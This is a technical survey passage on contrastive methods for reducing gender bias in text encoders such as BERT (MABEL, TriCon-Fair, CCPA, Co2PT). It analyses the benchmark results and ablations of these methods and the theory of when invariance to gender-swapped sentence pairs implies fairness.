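WinoBias tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to when the right answer contradicts a gender stereotype. Zhao and colleagues wrote 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations and used US labor statistics to decide which gender is typical of each. In "The guard admired the secretary and wanted her job", "her" refers to the secretary, which fits the stereotype. In "The secretary called the mover and asked her to come", "her" refers to the mover, although only 18% of movers are women.

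Grammar is enough to resolve the pronouns in these two examples, which belong to Type 2. Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world. For example, to resolve "his" in "The developer argued with the designer because his design cannot be implemented", a reader has to know that designers make designs. A system shows bias if it does better on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that go against it.

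He and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on OntoNotes, a standard collection of texts with marked references, then tested it on WinoBias. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of correct links that a system finds with the share of its links that are correct.

| Encoder | Type 1, fits stereotype | Type 1, against | Gap | Type 2, fits stereotype | Type 2, against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
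| BERT | 86.6 | 54.0 | 32.6 | 94.7 | 82.2 | 12.5 |
| Sent-Debias | 85.1 | 54.1 | 31.0 | 94.7 | 83.3 | 11.4 |
| FairFil | 85.8 | 53.2 | 32.5 | 91.4 | 77.4 | 14.0 |
| MABEL | 84.9 | 61.2 | 23.7 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 3.4 |

MABEL nearly closes the gap where grammar settles the question, but leaves most of it where only world knowledge does. Its F1 on OntoNotes itself was 73.5, the same as BERT's. This is probably the best evidence that MABEL affects more than associations, because the test checks right and wrong answers and the training data contain no marked references. (On Bias in Bios, the improvement was much smaller.)

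Changing the task's training data can narrow the gap further. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the OntoNotes texts, replaced names with placeholders and used debiased word vectors. This cut the Type 1 gap of an older neural system from 27.2 points to 2.1. The system's score rose from 47.7 to 60.3 on sentences that go against the stereotype but fell from 74.9 to 62.4 on those that fit it, so its average accuracy stayed the same. MABEL improved the average, but it was fine-tuned on the unbalanced OntoNotes texts, in which more than 80% of the people and groups referred to with a gendered pronoun are male.

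Zhao and colleagues caution that WinoBias can show that a system is biased, but not that it is unbiased. Researchers still use the test on much larger models. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) examines whether open language models are as accurate on it as their confidence suggests. Gemma-2-9B's confidence matched its accuracy worst overall, particularly for male pronouns. But old public tests become less reliable as training sets grow. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* warns that large models may have memorized Winogender, a similar test from the same year, and they may have memorized WinoBias too.

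### Which parts of MABEL matter

He and colleagues removed each loss in turn and trained MABEL again.

| Version | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs | Fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 74.0 | 50.8 | 0.983 |
| Without word prediction | 54.6 | 44.3 | 0.976 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 72.6 | 54.6 | 0.884 |
| Without the alignment loss | 72.6 | 54.2 | 0.890 |

Without the word-prediction loss, the LM score falls to 55.8, which sharply lowers ICAT. Bias-NLI results barely change. That test uses a newly trained classifier, which can adapt to the changed encodings.

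Removing either of the other losses barely worsens the StereoSet results but lowers fraction neutral to about BERT's level. This drop is surprising for the alignment loss, which has a tiny weight. The contrastive loss may do harm when the swapped hypotheses are among its negatives, and the alignment loss may limit that harm. SimCSE, which has neither swapping nor alignment, reached a fraction neutral of 0.951, compared with 0.890 for MABEL without alignment. The difference could also be chance, since BERT's score had a standard deviation of 0.05 across three runs.

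He et al. also replaced the alignment loss with two others that compare each sentence directly with its swapped copy. One was InfoNCE with a cosine critic, and the other was meant simply to maximize cosine similarity. Fraction neutral was 0.948 with the first and 0.927 with the second, compared with 0.983 for the default. This was not a fair test of pulling swapped sentences together, because MABEL's contrastive loss pushes a premise away from the swapped hypothesis and so worked against both replacements. The printed formula for the second also has a sign that would push hypotheses away from their swapped copies.

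The choice of positive pairs also made a large difference. In each version below, He and colleagues swapped the gendered words as before but took the pairs from a different source.

| Positive pairs | LM | SS | ICAT | Fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, SNLI and MNLI | 84.5 | 56.2 | 74.0 | 0.983 |
| Entailment, MNLI only | 85.8 | 55.7 | 76.1 | 0.927 |
| Entailment, SNLI only | 84.1 | 58.9 | 69.1 | 0.973 |
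| Neutral, SNLI | 82.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 | 0.945 |
| Contradiction, SNLI | 76.9 | 58.0 | 64.6 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrased questions | 76.9 | 57.9 | 64.6 | 0.938 |
| Machine-made paraphrases | 79.3 | 57.8 | 67.0 | 0.783 |
| Dropout copies | 78.4 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 0.809 |

The stereotype score (SS) varies by only about three points, and even contradictions bring it below BERT's 60.28. Entailment pairs give a higher ICAT mainly because they preserve language ability. Paraphrases and dropout copies lower BERT's LM score by five to seven points, which cancels most or all of the gain from fewer stereotyped choices. Variety also seems to help, since the MNLI pairs alone gave the best ICAT with only a fifth as many pairs as SNLI. He and colleagues suggest this is because MNLI has a broader vocabulary.

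### TriCon-Fair

In MABEL, the negatives are the other hypotheses in the batch. In *TriCon-Fair*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead choose a negative for each sentence. They build sets of three sentences from CrowS-Pairs, covering race, religion and other categories as well as gender. The starting sentence, called the anchor, is the more stereotyped of a pair, such as the sentence about the female astrophysicist's unexpected discovery. The positive is its less stereotyped counterpart, which in this example has "male" in place of "female". For the negative, a language model writes a variant of the anchor that reinforces the stereotype but changes something important, such as the profession. If that fails, they use a sentence from another category of bias. They then filter out sets with toxic text or a poorly matched positive.

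*IndiCASA* (2025) describes an encoder trained the opposite way, because its purpose is to measure bias in language models in the Indian context. Ordinary encoders rated a stereotype and its anti-stereotype about as similar to each other as two stereotypes. To help the encoder distinguish stereotypes from anti-stereotypes, the training pulls stereotypes together and pushes anti-stereotypes away from them.

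InfoNCE puts the positive and the negatives in a single fraction, so the pull on one depends on the similarity of the others. Lyu and colleagues use two separate terms instead:

$$L_{\text{Triplet}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_+-m_p}{\tau}\right)-\beta\log\!\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_--m_n}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

Here $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the anchor's cosine similarities with the positive and the negative, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, and the margins are $m_p=0.5$ and $m_n=0.2$. A word-prediction loss of equal weight preserves language ability.

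With these settings, the pull is weak. The pull term is 0.69 when the positive has a similarity of 0.5, but only 0.002 at 0.8. Gender could account for a tenth of the encoding's squared length and still leave the similarity at 0.8, so the loss hardly penalizes an encoder for keeping it. The push is much stronger. BERT's encodings occupy a narrow part of the space, so all three sentences may start out very similar. If both similarities are 0.9, the pull term is about 0.0003 and the push term, with $\beta=1$, is about 14. So at first, training mostly separates stereotyped sentences from one another and does little to bring the two versions of a sentence together.

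Lyu and colleagues tested TriCon-Fair on StereoSet with four models: BERT, its compact variant ALBERT, and two models that generate text, GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table shows each score before and after training, with a dash where they give no score.

| Model | Gender SS | Race SS | Religion SS | LM | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 → 55.68 | 57.03 → 56.82 | 59.70 → 57.13 | 84.17 → 82.89 | 69.02 → 72.05 |
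| ALBERT | 59.93 → 56.33 | 57.51 → 55.42 | 60.32 → 56.58 | 89.77 → 86.71 | 73.16 → 76.11 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 → 55.43 | 58.90 → 57.33 | 63.26 → 58.31 | 91.01 → 90.58 | 69.90 → 77.86 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.25 → 52.53 | 43.36 → 45.47 | – → 56.12 | – → 92.48 | – → 89.95 |

The gender score moved closer to 50 in all four models, most of all in GPT-2. After fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on an NLI task and a sentiment task.

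Lyu and colleagues average the three stereotype scores before applying the ICAT formula, so biases in opposite directions can cancel. Llama 2 leans towards anti-stereotypes on race and towards stereotypes on religion. If the formula is applied to each category first, its ICAT is about 84.4 instead of 89.95. That is still better than any other method they tried on Llama 2, the best of which would score about 82.0 by the same calculation.

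The averaging also affects the comparison with MABEL. The same paper lists MABEL's ICAT as 73.07, but that figure covers gender only. On gender alone, TriCon-Fair's scores for BERT give an ICAT of 73.47, so the two methods are about equal.

To test whether the chosen negative helps, Lyu and colleagues replaced the triplet loss with an ordinary contrastive loss on pairs. BERT's gender SS rose from 55.68 to 57.12, so pairs alone account for about two-thirds of the improvement over untreated BERT. The reported ICAT barely changed, from 72.30 to 72.19, but the 72.30 is doubtful. The ablation gives the full model an LM score of 84.17, while the main table gives it 82.89 and lists 84.17 for untreated BERT. With the gender SS of 55.68, an LM score of 84.17 gives an ICAT of 74.61, and 82.89 gives 73.47. The triplet's advantage is then 1.3 to 2.4 points instead of 0.1. Lyu and colleagues don't report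 how much their results vary between runs, but MABEL's SS had a standard deviation of 0.69 across three runs, so even a 2.4-point advantage would need to be confirmed with repeated runs.

TriCon-Fair trains on CrowS-Pairs, so that dataset can't also be used to test it. StereoSet is a separate dataset, but it too consists of short sentences about stereotypes from crowdworkers in the United States. MABEL was trained on photo captions and general text, so its gains on StereoSet are stronger evidence that its training carries over to new material. Lyu and colleagues did not test TriCon-Fair on Bias-NLI, WinoBias or Bias in Bios, so its effect on a model's inferences and decisions is unknown.

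## Contrastive training with learned prompts

CCPA and Co2PT, two methods from 2023, keep the plain swapped pair, unlike MABEL and TriCon-Fair. Both put a few trained vectors, called a continuous prompt, in front of each sentence. CCPA uses the prompt to exaggerate the difference between the two sentences, then trains the encoder to remove this larger difference. Co2PT uses the prompt itself to remove the difference and leaves the encoder unchanged. Both methods lower measured bias, but CCPA's ablations only partly support the idea that the harder training task is the reason.

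### Prompts without words

An ordinary prompt is text that steers a language model. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) gives the example "The following text contains violence", followed by the text and a gap for the model to answer yes or no. The model looks up a vector for each word of the prompt, and those vectors influence how it processes the rest of the input.

A continuous prompt is made of vectors that training adjusts directly, so they don't have to correspond to anything in the vocabulary. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, call them "virtual tokens". They left the language model unchanged and trained a prompt with 0.1% as many parameters, which did about as well as training the whole model when there was plenty of data. For models with over a billion parameters, the prompt can be less than 0.01% of the model's size, according to *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient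 Prompt Tuning* (2021).

In *ADEPT*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to use this technique for debiasing. They train a prompt so that the average vector for male words and the average vector for female words have the same pattern of distances to neutral words such as "science". A second loss term keeps the encoder's output close to what it was without the prompt. ADEPT needs sentences that contain gendered words but, unlike CCPA and Co2PT, doesn't compare a sentence with its own gender-swapped copy.

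### CCPA's two stages

Li and colleagues illustrate CCPA with the pair "Women always get into situations" and "Men always get into situations". They put the same prompt of three, six or nine vectors before both sentences. A small network, the generator, produces the vectors.

In the first stage, BERT stays fixed and only the generator learns. With $z$ and $z'$ as the encodings of the two sentences, it minimizes

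$$L_{\text{PT}}=\cos(z,z')+\alpha\,L_{\text{mahal}}$$

Minimizing the cosine pushes the two sentences' encodings apart. Both sentences get the same prompt, so the prompt can only separate them by changing how BERT encodes them. A written prompt like "The gender of this person is" might have a similar effect by making gender influence the encoding more.

Pushing without limit could turn the encodings into nonsense. The second term, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far they have strayed from BERT's usual encodings:

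$$L_{\text{mahal}}=\sqrt{(z-S)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-S)}$$

$S$ stands for the encodings of the training sentences without a prompt (presumably their average), and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. If the numbers were uncorrelated, the formula would divide each deviation by that number's standard deviation. A shift of 0.3 would count as 3 for a number with a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.3 for a number with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt can therefore move encodings with little penalty in directions in which sentences already differ a lot. With 768 numbers, a typical sentence is about $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$ from the average. CCPA sets $\alpha$ to 0.005, so the term contributes about 0.14, while the cosine can vary between −1 and 1.

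In the second stage the generator stays fixed and BERT learns, with the prompts still in front of the sentences. The paper prints this contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{NCE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}$$

The total is $L_{\text{NCE}}+\beta L_{\text{MLM}}$, where $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's word-prediction loss and $\beta=1$.

The signs in the printed sum are inconsistent. Li and colleagues say that training maximizes $L_{\text{NCE}}$, which would pull each pair together, but training also has to minimize the word-prediction loss. Minimizing the sum as printed would push the pairs apart, and maximizing it would ruin word prediction. The first term is probably missing a minus sign, since CCPA lowered bias and kept BERT's language ability.

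The denominator is also unusual because it contains only originals, including sentence $i$ itself. The loss pushes originals away from each other, but it separates a swapped copy from other sentences only indirectly, by pulling the copy towards its original. This should matter little once the two sentences in each pair have nearly the same encoding. However, if a batch contains both "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" as originals, the loss pulls "He is a doctor" towards "She is a doctor" and also pushes it away.

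### Whether harder pairs help

Li and colleagues argue that swapping a word or two changes a sentence too little, so the encoder quickly fits these small differences and then performs poorly on new sentences, especially when training text is scarce. They take their remedy from adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to be difficult.

There is some mathematical basis for this. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two encodings, the cosine changes with $\theta$ at a rate of $\sin\theta$. The sine is 0.20 for a pair with a cosine of 0.98 and 0.87 for a pair with a cosine of 0.5, so the second pair gets a correction more than four times as strong. But giving the contrastive loss more weight would also strengthen the correction, so the prompts are worth using only if they bring out gender information that ordinary pairs don't reveal.

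The ablation on BERT gives a partial test.

| Version | Average SEAT | LM | SS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 0.621 | 84.17 | 60.28 | 66.86 | 57.86 |
| Contrastive loss alone | 0.424 | 61.85 | 53.98 | 56.92 | 34.59 |
| Contrastive and word-prediction losses, no prompt | 0.347 | 81.32 | 54.82 | 73.48 | 60.38 |
| CCPA, 3 vectors | 0.249 | 84.44 | 56.61 | 73.28 | 51.57 |
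| CCPA, 6 vectors | 0.209 | 82.40 | 55.36 | 73.56 | 51.57 |
| CCPA, 9 vectors | 0.174 | 82.62 | 54.80 | 74.68 | 49.06 |
| 3 vectors, without word prediction | 0.258 | 79.34 | 57.31 | 67.75 | 47.17 |
| 3 vectors, without Mahalanobis term | 0.266 | 78.94 | 56.13 | 69.26 | 50.31 |

Training without a prompt achieves 74% of the drop in SEAT that CCPA achieves with three vectors. The prompts seem to help, because the SEAT effect falls steadily as they get longer. The evidence for them is much weaker on StereoSet, where the version without a prompt has a better SS than CCPA with three vectors and about the same ICAT.

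The ablation also can't show that difficulty is what helps, because adding any fixed vectors in front of the sentences changes the training, whether or not they push the pairs apart. Testing this would take a control with random vectors or with a prompt trained for some other purpose.

The simplest version of the method uses only the contrastive loss, with swapped pairs, a cosine critic and a trainable encoder. It removes about a third of the SEAT effect overall, but the effect for science and arts with gender terms rose from 0.783 to 0.927. Its LM score of 61.85 is much closer to guessing (50) than to BERT's 84.17. Its SS of 53.98 is the best in the table, but that means little with such a low LM score.

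The CrowS-Pairs score of 34.59 is further from the ideal of 50 than BERT's. Every CrowS-Pairs score in the ablation equals a whole number out of 159, so Li and colleagues seem to have used 159 of the 262 gender pairs. On that basis the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 55 pairs. Random guessing would give about 80, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the model leans clearly the other way. That doesn't have to mean that it learned to resist stereotypes. If most of these pairs stereotype women, a damaged model that gave male words a higher probability everywhere would get a similar score. (The whole numbers also suggest that the scores come from single runs, although the paper says it averages three.)

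Word prediction repairs most of this damage, as it did for MABEL, but more surprisingly, so does a prompt. Without the word-prediction loss, the LM score is 79.34 with three prompt vectors and 61.85 with none, possibly because BERT learns to behave differently mainly when the vectors are present, so a test without them would show less change. Lyu and colleagues also found a smaller drop when they trained TriCon-Fair without word prediction, with an LM score of 80.10. Their loss pulls pairs together only weakly, and they had far fewer training sentences.

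The Mahalanobis term also helps, since removing it lowered the LM score by 2.6 to 5.5 points, depending on prompt length. The term is used only in the first stage, so a prompt that distorts the encodings apparently makes the second stage more harmful.

### CCPA compared with other methods

With three vectors, CCPA had the lowest average SEAT effect of the methods Li and colleagues compared, well below Sent-Debias (0.436), FairFil (0.471) and MABEL (0.499). Not every test improved, and the effect for career and family with gender terms moved further from zero, from 0.090 to −0.317. CCPA's ICAT score was effectively the same as MABEL's 73.07. On Bias-NLI, CCPA came second to MABEL, with a fraction neutral of 0.932.

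CCPA also reduced bias in two other small encoders. The average SEAT effect fell from 0.883 to 0.152 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and from 0.797 to 0.421 for ELECTRA. DistilBERT lost almost three points of LM score, while ELECTRA kept its language ability and its ICAT rose from 71.24 to 79.61.

After fine-tuning on nine GLUE tasks, BERT with CCPA averaged 78.98, compared with 79.24 for untreated BERT. The CDA baseline averaged only 62.77. On the grammar task, CDA scored 2.07, about chance level, while BERT scored 56.78. CDA doesn't normally do this much harm, so something probably went wrong when Li and colleagues retrained BERT on their small set of swapped sentences. CCPA's lead over CDA is therefore weak evidence in its favor.

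### CD3

CCPA changes all of BERT's parameters. A year later, *Mitigating social biases of pre-trained language models via contrastive self-debiasing* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced CD3, which also makes the pairs harder but leaves the encoder fixed. CD3 automatically searches for prompts that make the encodings of different groups differ as much as possible, and adds these prompts to the swapped pairs. The contrastive loss then trains an adapter, a small network added to the encoder. Adapters have more parameters than prompts but far fewer than the encoder. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* cites earlier work in which adapters with 2% to 4% as many parameters as the large version of BERT came close to the results of training the whole model.

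CD3 outperformed the methods it was compared with at reducing both gender and racial bias in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and it preserved the encoders' language ability. A user can also remove an adapter to restore the original encoder, which is a practical advantage over retraining.

### Co2PT

CCPA and CD3 debias an encoder before anyone knows what it will be used for. Bias can return when the encoder is later trained on a task, so *Co2PT* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies the contrastive loss during that training. It keeps BERT fixed, puts 20 vectors, called prompts, in front of the input at every layer, and trains them together with a simple classifier on top. If each vector has 768 numbers, the prompts for BERT's 12 layers have about 184,000 parameters in total, or 0.2% of the number in BERT. *Co2PT* uses prompts at every layer because prompts at the input alone tend to do worse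 than fine-tuning, particularly in small models.

The swapped pairs come from the task's own training data, so the method needs no extra text. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{CL}}$$

where $L_{\text{CL}}$ is the usual InfoNCE loss on swapped pairs, with cosine similarity, a temperature of 0.05 and $\alpha=1$. If an example consists of two sentences, as in natural language inference, Dong and colleagues swap the gendered words in both and encode the two sentences together.

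They tested Co2PT on Bias-NLI, Bias in Bios and Bias-STS-B. The last uses STS-B, a task in which a model rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. An unbiased model should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". The bias score is the average difference between these two ratings over 16,980 sentence pairs.

| Training | Bias-STS-B, difference | Bias-NLI, fraction neutral | Accuracy on SNLI | Bias in Bios, root-mean-square gap |
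|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.282 | 0.868 | 90.9% | 11.9 points |
| BERT, fine-tuned with CDA | 0.131 | 0.942 | 90.5% | 11.3 points |
| MABEL, fine-tuned | 0.066 | 0.892 | 91.1% | 12.6 points |
| Prompts, no contrastive loss | 0.321 | 0.812 | 89.8% | 12.9 points |
| Co2PT | 0.058 | 0.965 | 88.6% | 12.3 points |

Prompts trained without the contrastive loss are more biased than ordinary fine-tuning on all three tests, so keeping BERT fixed does not prevent bias. Adding the contrastive loss greatly reduces bias on the first two tests. On Bias-STS-B, the share of ratings that differed by more than 0.3 fell from 36.9% to 0.5%.

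Co2PT's lead over the best alternatives is small. On Bias-STS-B, the gap between its difference of 0.058 and MABEL's 0.066 is within the variation between runs (the standard deviations over three runs are 0.009 and 0.011). Its lead over CDA on Bias-NLI is also about the size of the variation between runs, and comes with a loss of almost two points of accuracy on SNLI. MABEL scores much lower in this comparison than the 0.977 that He and colleagues reported, possibly in part because Dong and colleagues used all 1.9 million Bias-NLI pairs instead of a subset.

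On Bias in Bios, Co2PT has a larger root-mean-square gap than ordinary fine-tuning, and CDA has the smallest. Co2PT has the smallest overall gap, 2.5 points compared with 2.8 for fine-tuned BERT, but the overall gap is less informative.

Differences between the tests probably explain this pattern. Bias-STS-B compares a model's output before and after a gender swap, and the contrastive loss trains the model on almost exactly this comparison. If the two versions have the same encoding, any classifier gives them the same rating. Bias in Bios compares biographies of different people, and men and women in the same occupation may describe their work in different ways that a gender swap doesn't change.

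### What Co2PT's ablations add

Dong and colleagues tried other contrastive losses on Bias-STS-B, always with prompts and a fixed BERT.

| Contrastive loss | Data for the contrastive loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.321 |
| None, but training on swapped copies (CDA) | – | 0.291 |
| MABEL's positives and negatives | Swapped task data | 0.271 |
| MABEL's positives and negatives | MABEL's entailment pairs | 0.207 |
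| Dropout copies as positives | Task data, not swapped | 0.161 |
| Swapped copies as positives | MABEL's entailment pairs | 0.080 |
| Swapped copies as positives (Co2PT) | Swapped task data | 0.058 |

With the same data, pulling a sentence towards its gender-swapped copy works far better than MABEL's arrangement. This is expected if using swapped sentences as negatives trains an encoder to keep gender information. The comparison is fairer than the one He and colleagues made because the two losses here don't conflict.

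Dropout copies achieve about 60% of Co2PT's reduction, which is harder to explain because they involve no gender swap. Perhaps contrastive training makes the encodings less sensitive to small changes of any kind, including the change from "man" to "woman". Whatever the reason, a good part of the improvement isn't specific to gender. Adding dropout copies to Co2PT for the examples without gendered words made the result worse, with a difference of 0.117.

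Co2PT's results also depend on which vector represents the sentence. Dong and colleagues normally use the vector for the special marker at the front. When they used the average of the word vectors instead, the difference rose to 0.390, which is worse than with no contrastive loss. The average includes the vectors for "man" and "woman", and prompts may have trouble making those two vectors alike while BERT stays fixed.

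Temperatures of 0.005 and 0.05 worked about equally well, but a temperature of 0.5 reduced bias less. Giving the contrastive loss a lower weight also made the reduction in bias smaller.

### Adding Co2PT to debiased encoders

Dong and colleagues also applied Co2PT to three encoders that others had already debiased. Context-Debias retrains an encoder to remove gender information from neutral words. Auto-Debias searches for prompts that make the model complete sentences about men and women differently, then trains the model to complete them similarly.

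| Encoder | Fine-tuned | With Co2PT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 0.282 | 0.058 |
| Context-Debias | 0.332 | 0.088 |
| Auto-Debias | 0.312 | 0.068 |
| MABEL | 0.066 | 0.068 |

These are again differences on Bias-STS-B. Co2PT brings every encoder to roughly the same level, and BERT with no earlier debiasing does at least as well as the others. On this test, earlier debiasing therefore adds nothing once Co2PT is in use, although Dong and colleagues present applying Co2PT as a way to make debiased encoders work on real tasks. Of the three, only MABEL does well without Co2PT.

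*BATED* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the team behind CCPA, notes that debiasing an encoder in advance doesn't necessarily help on later tasks. It uses contrastive learning to train a deliberately biased "teacher" model. During training on the task, the teacher helps split each encoding into a biased part and a fair part, and the model uses only the fair part for the task. The task data therefore need no gender labels.

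Work on current models also uses swapped pairs during training, but applies them to a model's answers instead of its encodings. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for following instructions well, perpetuates bias. To counter this, it adjusts the rewards so that two prompts that differ only in demographic details have the same expected reward. The adjustment applies only where those details should not affect the correct answer, and the paper comes with about 2,500 prompt pairs labeled accordingly.

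## Three meanings of insensitivity to gender

An encoder can be insensitive to gender in at least three ways. It can give both sentences of a gender-swapped pair the same encoding. It can produce encodings that reveal nothing about people's gender. Or it can produce encodings that reveal nothing about gender when we compare only people with the same correct label, such as the same occupation. Contrastive training on swapped pairs is designed to achieve only the first, and an encoder that achieves it perfectly can still reveal the gender of many people.

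### Definitions and examples

Let $f(x)$ be the encoding of a text $x$, $x'$ its swapped copy, $G$ the gender of the person described and $Y$ the correct label.

- Pairwise invariance means that $f(x)=f(x')$ for every swapped pair.
- Independence means that $P(f(X)=z\mid G=\text{woman})=P(f(X)=z\mid G=\text{man})$ for every encoding $z$. No probe can then predict gender better than by always guessing the more common one.
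- Independence given the label means that the same equation holds within each group of people who share a label $Y=y$.

*Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi, Chang and colleagues, 2022) applies the last condition to a classifier's output, where it is called equalized odds. The classifier must have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate for women and men. If the encodings are independent of gender given the label, every classifier that uses only those encodings satisfies equalized odds.

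We can see how the definitions differ by considering biographies of 100 women (90 nurses and 10 surgeons) and 100 men (10 nurses and 90 surgeons). The table shows five encoders that each record only one thing about a biography.

| What the encoding records | Pairwise invariance | Independence | Independence given occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Occupation | yes | no | yes |
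| Whether the text mentions Wellesley, a women's college | yes | no | no |
| Whether the person's gender is the usual one for the occupation | no | yes | no |
| Gender, scrambled by word count | no | yes | yes |

The output of the encoder that records occupation does not depend on pronouns, but a probe that predicts "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 90% of the time. The Wellesley encoder is also invariant, because swapping pronouns does not change the college's name. The encoder in the fourth row gives the same value to 90% of the women and 90% of the men, so its output by itself reveals nothing about gender, but among nurses it separates women from men perfectly.

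The encoder in the last row outputs 1 for women whose biographies have an even number of words and for men whose biographies have an odd number, and 0 for everyone else. Swapping words one for one doesn't change the count, so the output flips for every pair. If even and odd counts are equally common in every group, the output still carries no information about anyone's gender.

Independent encodings can make a classifier less accurate, because it has to label the same share of women and men as nurses. In the example, it can classify at most 120 of the 200 people correctly, whereas an encoder that records occupation would allow it to classify all of them correctly. This is why Chi and colleagues prefer equalized odds.

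Real biographies resemble the Wellesley case. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles from biographies and could still predict gender better than chance. An invariant encoder that kept the rest of the text would probably reveal gender about as well, even within a single occupation. The problem is worse if the gender in question is the writer's. "I led a team of six engineers" contains no gendered word, so its gender-swapped copy is identical and every encoder is invariant on the pair.

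### What invariance implies in theory

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, do connect invariance with the other two properties, but for a different kind of copy. They consider the text that would have existed if one attribute, such as gender, had been different. In such a copy, a Wellesley graduate's biography would presumably name another college. They prove that a model with the same output for all such versions also satisfies an independence condition, which depends on how the data arose:

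- If the label influences the text, as an occupation influences a biography, the output is independent of the attribute given the label. This assumes that the attribute doesn't itself cause the label, which is doubtful for gender and occupation.
- If the text influences the label, as when readers vote on how helpful a review is, the output is independent of the attribute outright, provided that the way the data were selected doesn't distort the relationship.

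A word swap leaves "Wellesley" in place, so neither guarantee applies to it.

Independence doesn't imply invariance, even for ideal copies. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that independence sets no lower limit on how often the two versions get the same output. One of its examples works like the word-count encoder, which is independent of gender but never invariant. The paper also shows that, when all variables are discrete, invariant outputs can almost always depend only on things the attribute doesn't influence. If gender influenced everything in a biography, only a constant output would be invariant. Invariance to a word swap is much easier to achieve because the swap changes little.

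### The content and style theorem

The strongest theoretical support for training on pairs is the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. It assumes that a smooth, reversible process produces each input $x$ from content variables $c$ and style variables $s$. A second version, $\tilde x$, has the same content but a different style. The encoder $g$ outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

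$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

The first term pulls the encodings of the two versions together, and the second, the entropy of the encodings, rewards spreading all the encodings out. By the theorem, the best encoder has the form $g(x)=h(c)$, where $h$ is reversible, so it keeps all the content and none of the style.

The proof begins with an encoder that doesn't depend on style and spreads the content evenly. It reaches the lowest possible loss, so any other encoder that does so must also give both versions the same encoding. If such an encoder depended on style somewhere, a small change of style would change its output. The second versions include such small changes, so some pairs would have different encodings, which contradicts the previous step. Finally, an encoder that spreads its output evenly over all the available numbers can't have lost any content.

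Gender-swapped sentences meet few of the theorem's conditions.

| Condition | Gender-swapped sentences |
|---|---|
| The content stays exactly the same | Holds if the swap is correct |
| Style varies continuously | "He" and "she" have nothing between them |
| Style changes at random, including by small amounts | The swap always changes one gender to the other |
| Style variables don't change in lockstep | All the gendered words change together |
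| The encoding has one number for each content variable | BERT's encoding has 768 numbers, and nobody knows how many content variables a sentence has |
| Training finds the best encoder, with unlimited data | Real training stops early and uses limited data |

The conditions on how style can change matter in practice. Swapping genders turns "He loves his mother" into "She loves her father", which changes each person's gender but leaves the parent and child with different genders. An encoder can record that their genders differ without increasing the loss, so this counts as content in training. If another clue reveals the child's gender, the parent's can then be inferred from the encoding. Changing each person's gender separately would produce four versions of the sentence, and an encoder invariant across all four couldn't record whether the genders differ.

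The size of the encoding also affects whether it includes style. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoding more dimensions than there were content variables, the encoder used the extra dimensions for style, because that increased the entropy.

Even if every condition held, the best encoder would keep indirect clues to gender such as "nurse" and "Wellesley", because the swap leaves them unchanged.

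Another difficulty is that editing a finished picture or text may not cleanly change one underlying variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of three-dimensional objects and trained encoders on pairs of them. A classifier identified the object from the encodings perfectly (a score of 1.00) when they changed the hues in the scene before rendering the second picture, but scored only 0.42 when they instead distorted the colors of the finished picture. A word swap is the second kind of edit, because it changes the finished text but not the facts behind it.

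### From training pairs to new sentences

Training matches the encodings of the training pairs, but an encoder is only useful if the match extends to other sentences. A linear filter shows what this requires. Let $A$ be the filter's matrix and $d=E(x)-E(x')$ the difference between BERT's encodings of a sentence and its copy. The filter gives both the same output exactly when

$$Ad=0$$

If this equation holds for all the training pairs, it also holds for any new pair whose difference is a weighted sum of the training differences. It may fail for a difference that points in a new direction, as could happen with a word missing from the list, such as "duchess". More varied training pairs cover more directions, but if their differences span all 768 dimensions, only $A=0$ satisfies every equation, and the filter gives every sentence the same encoding. A useful linear filter can therefore be exactly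 invariant only if the differences from swapping gender span fewer than 768 dimensions.

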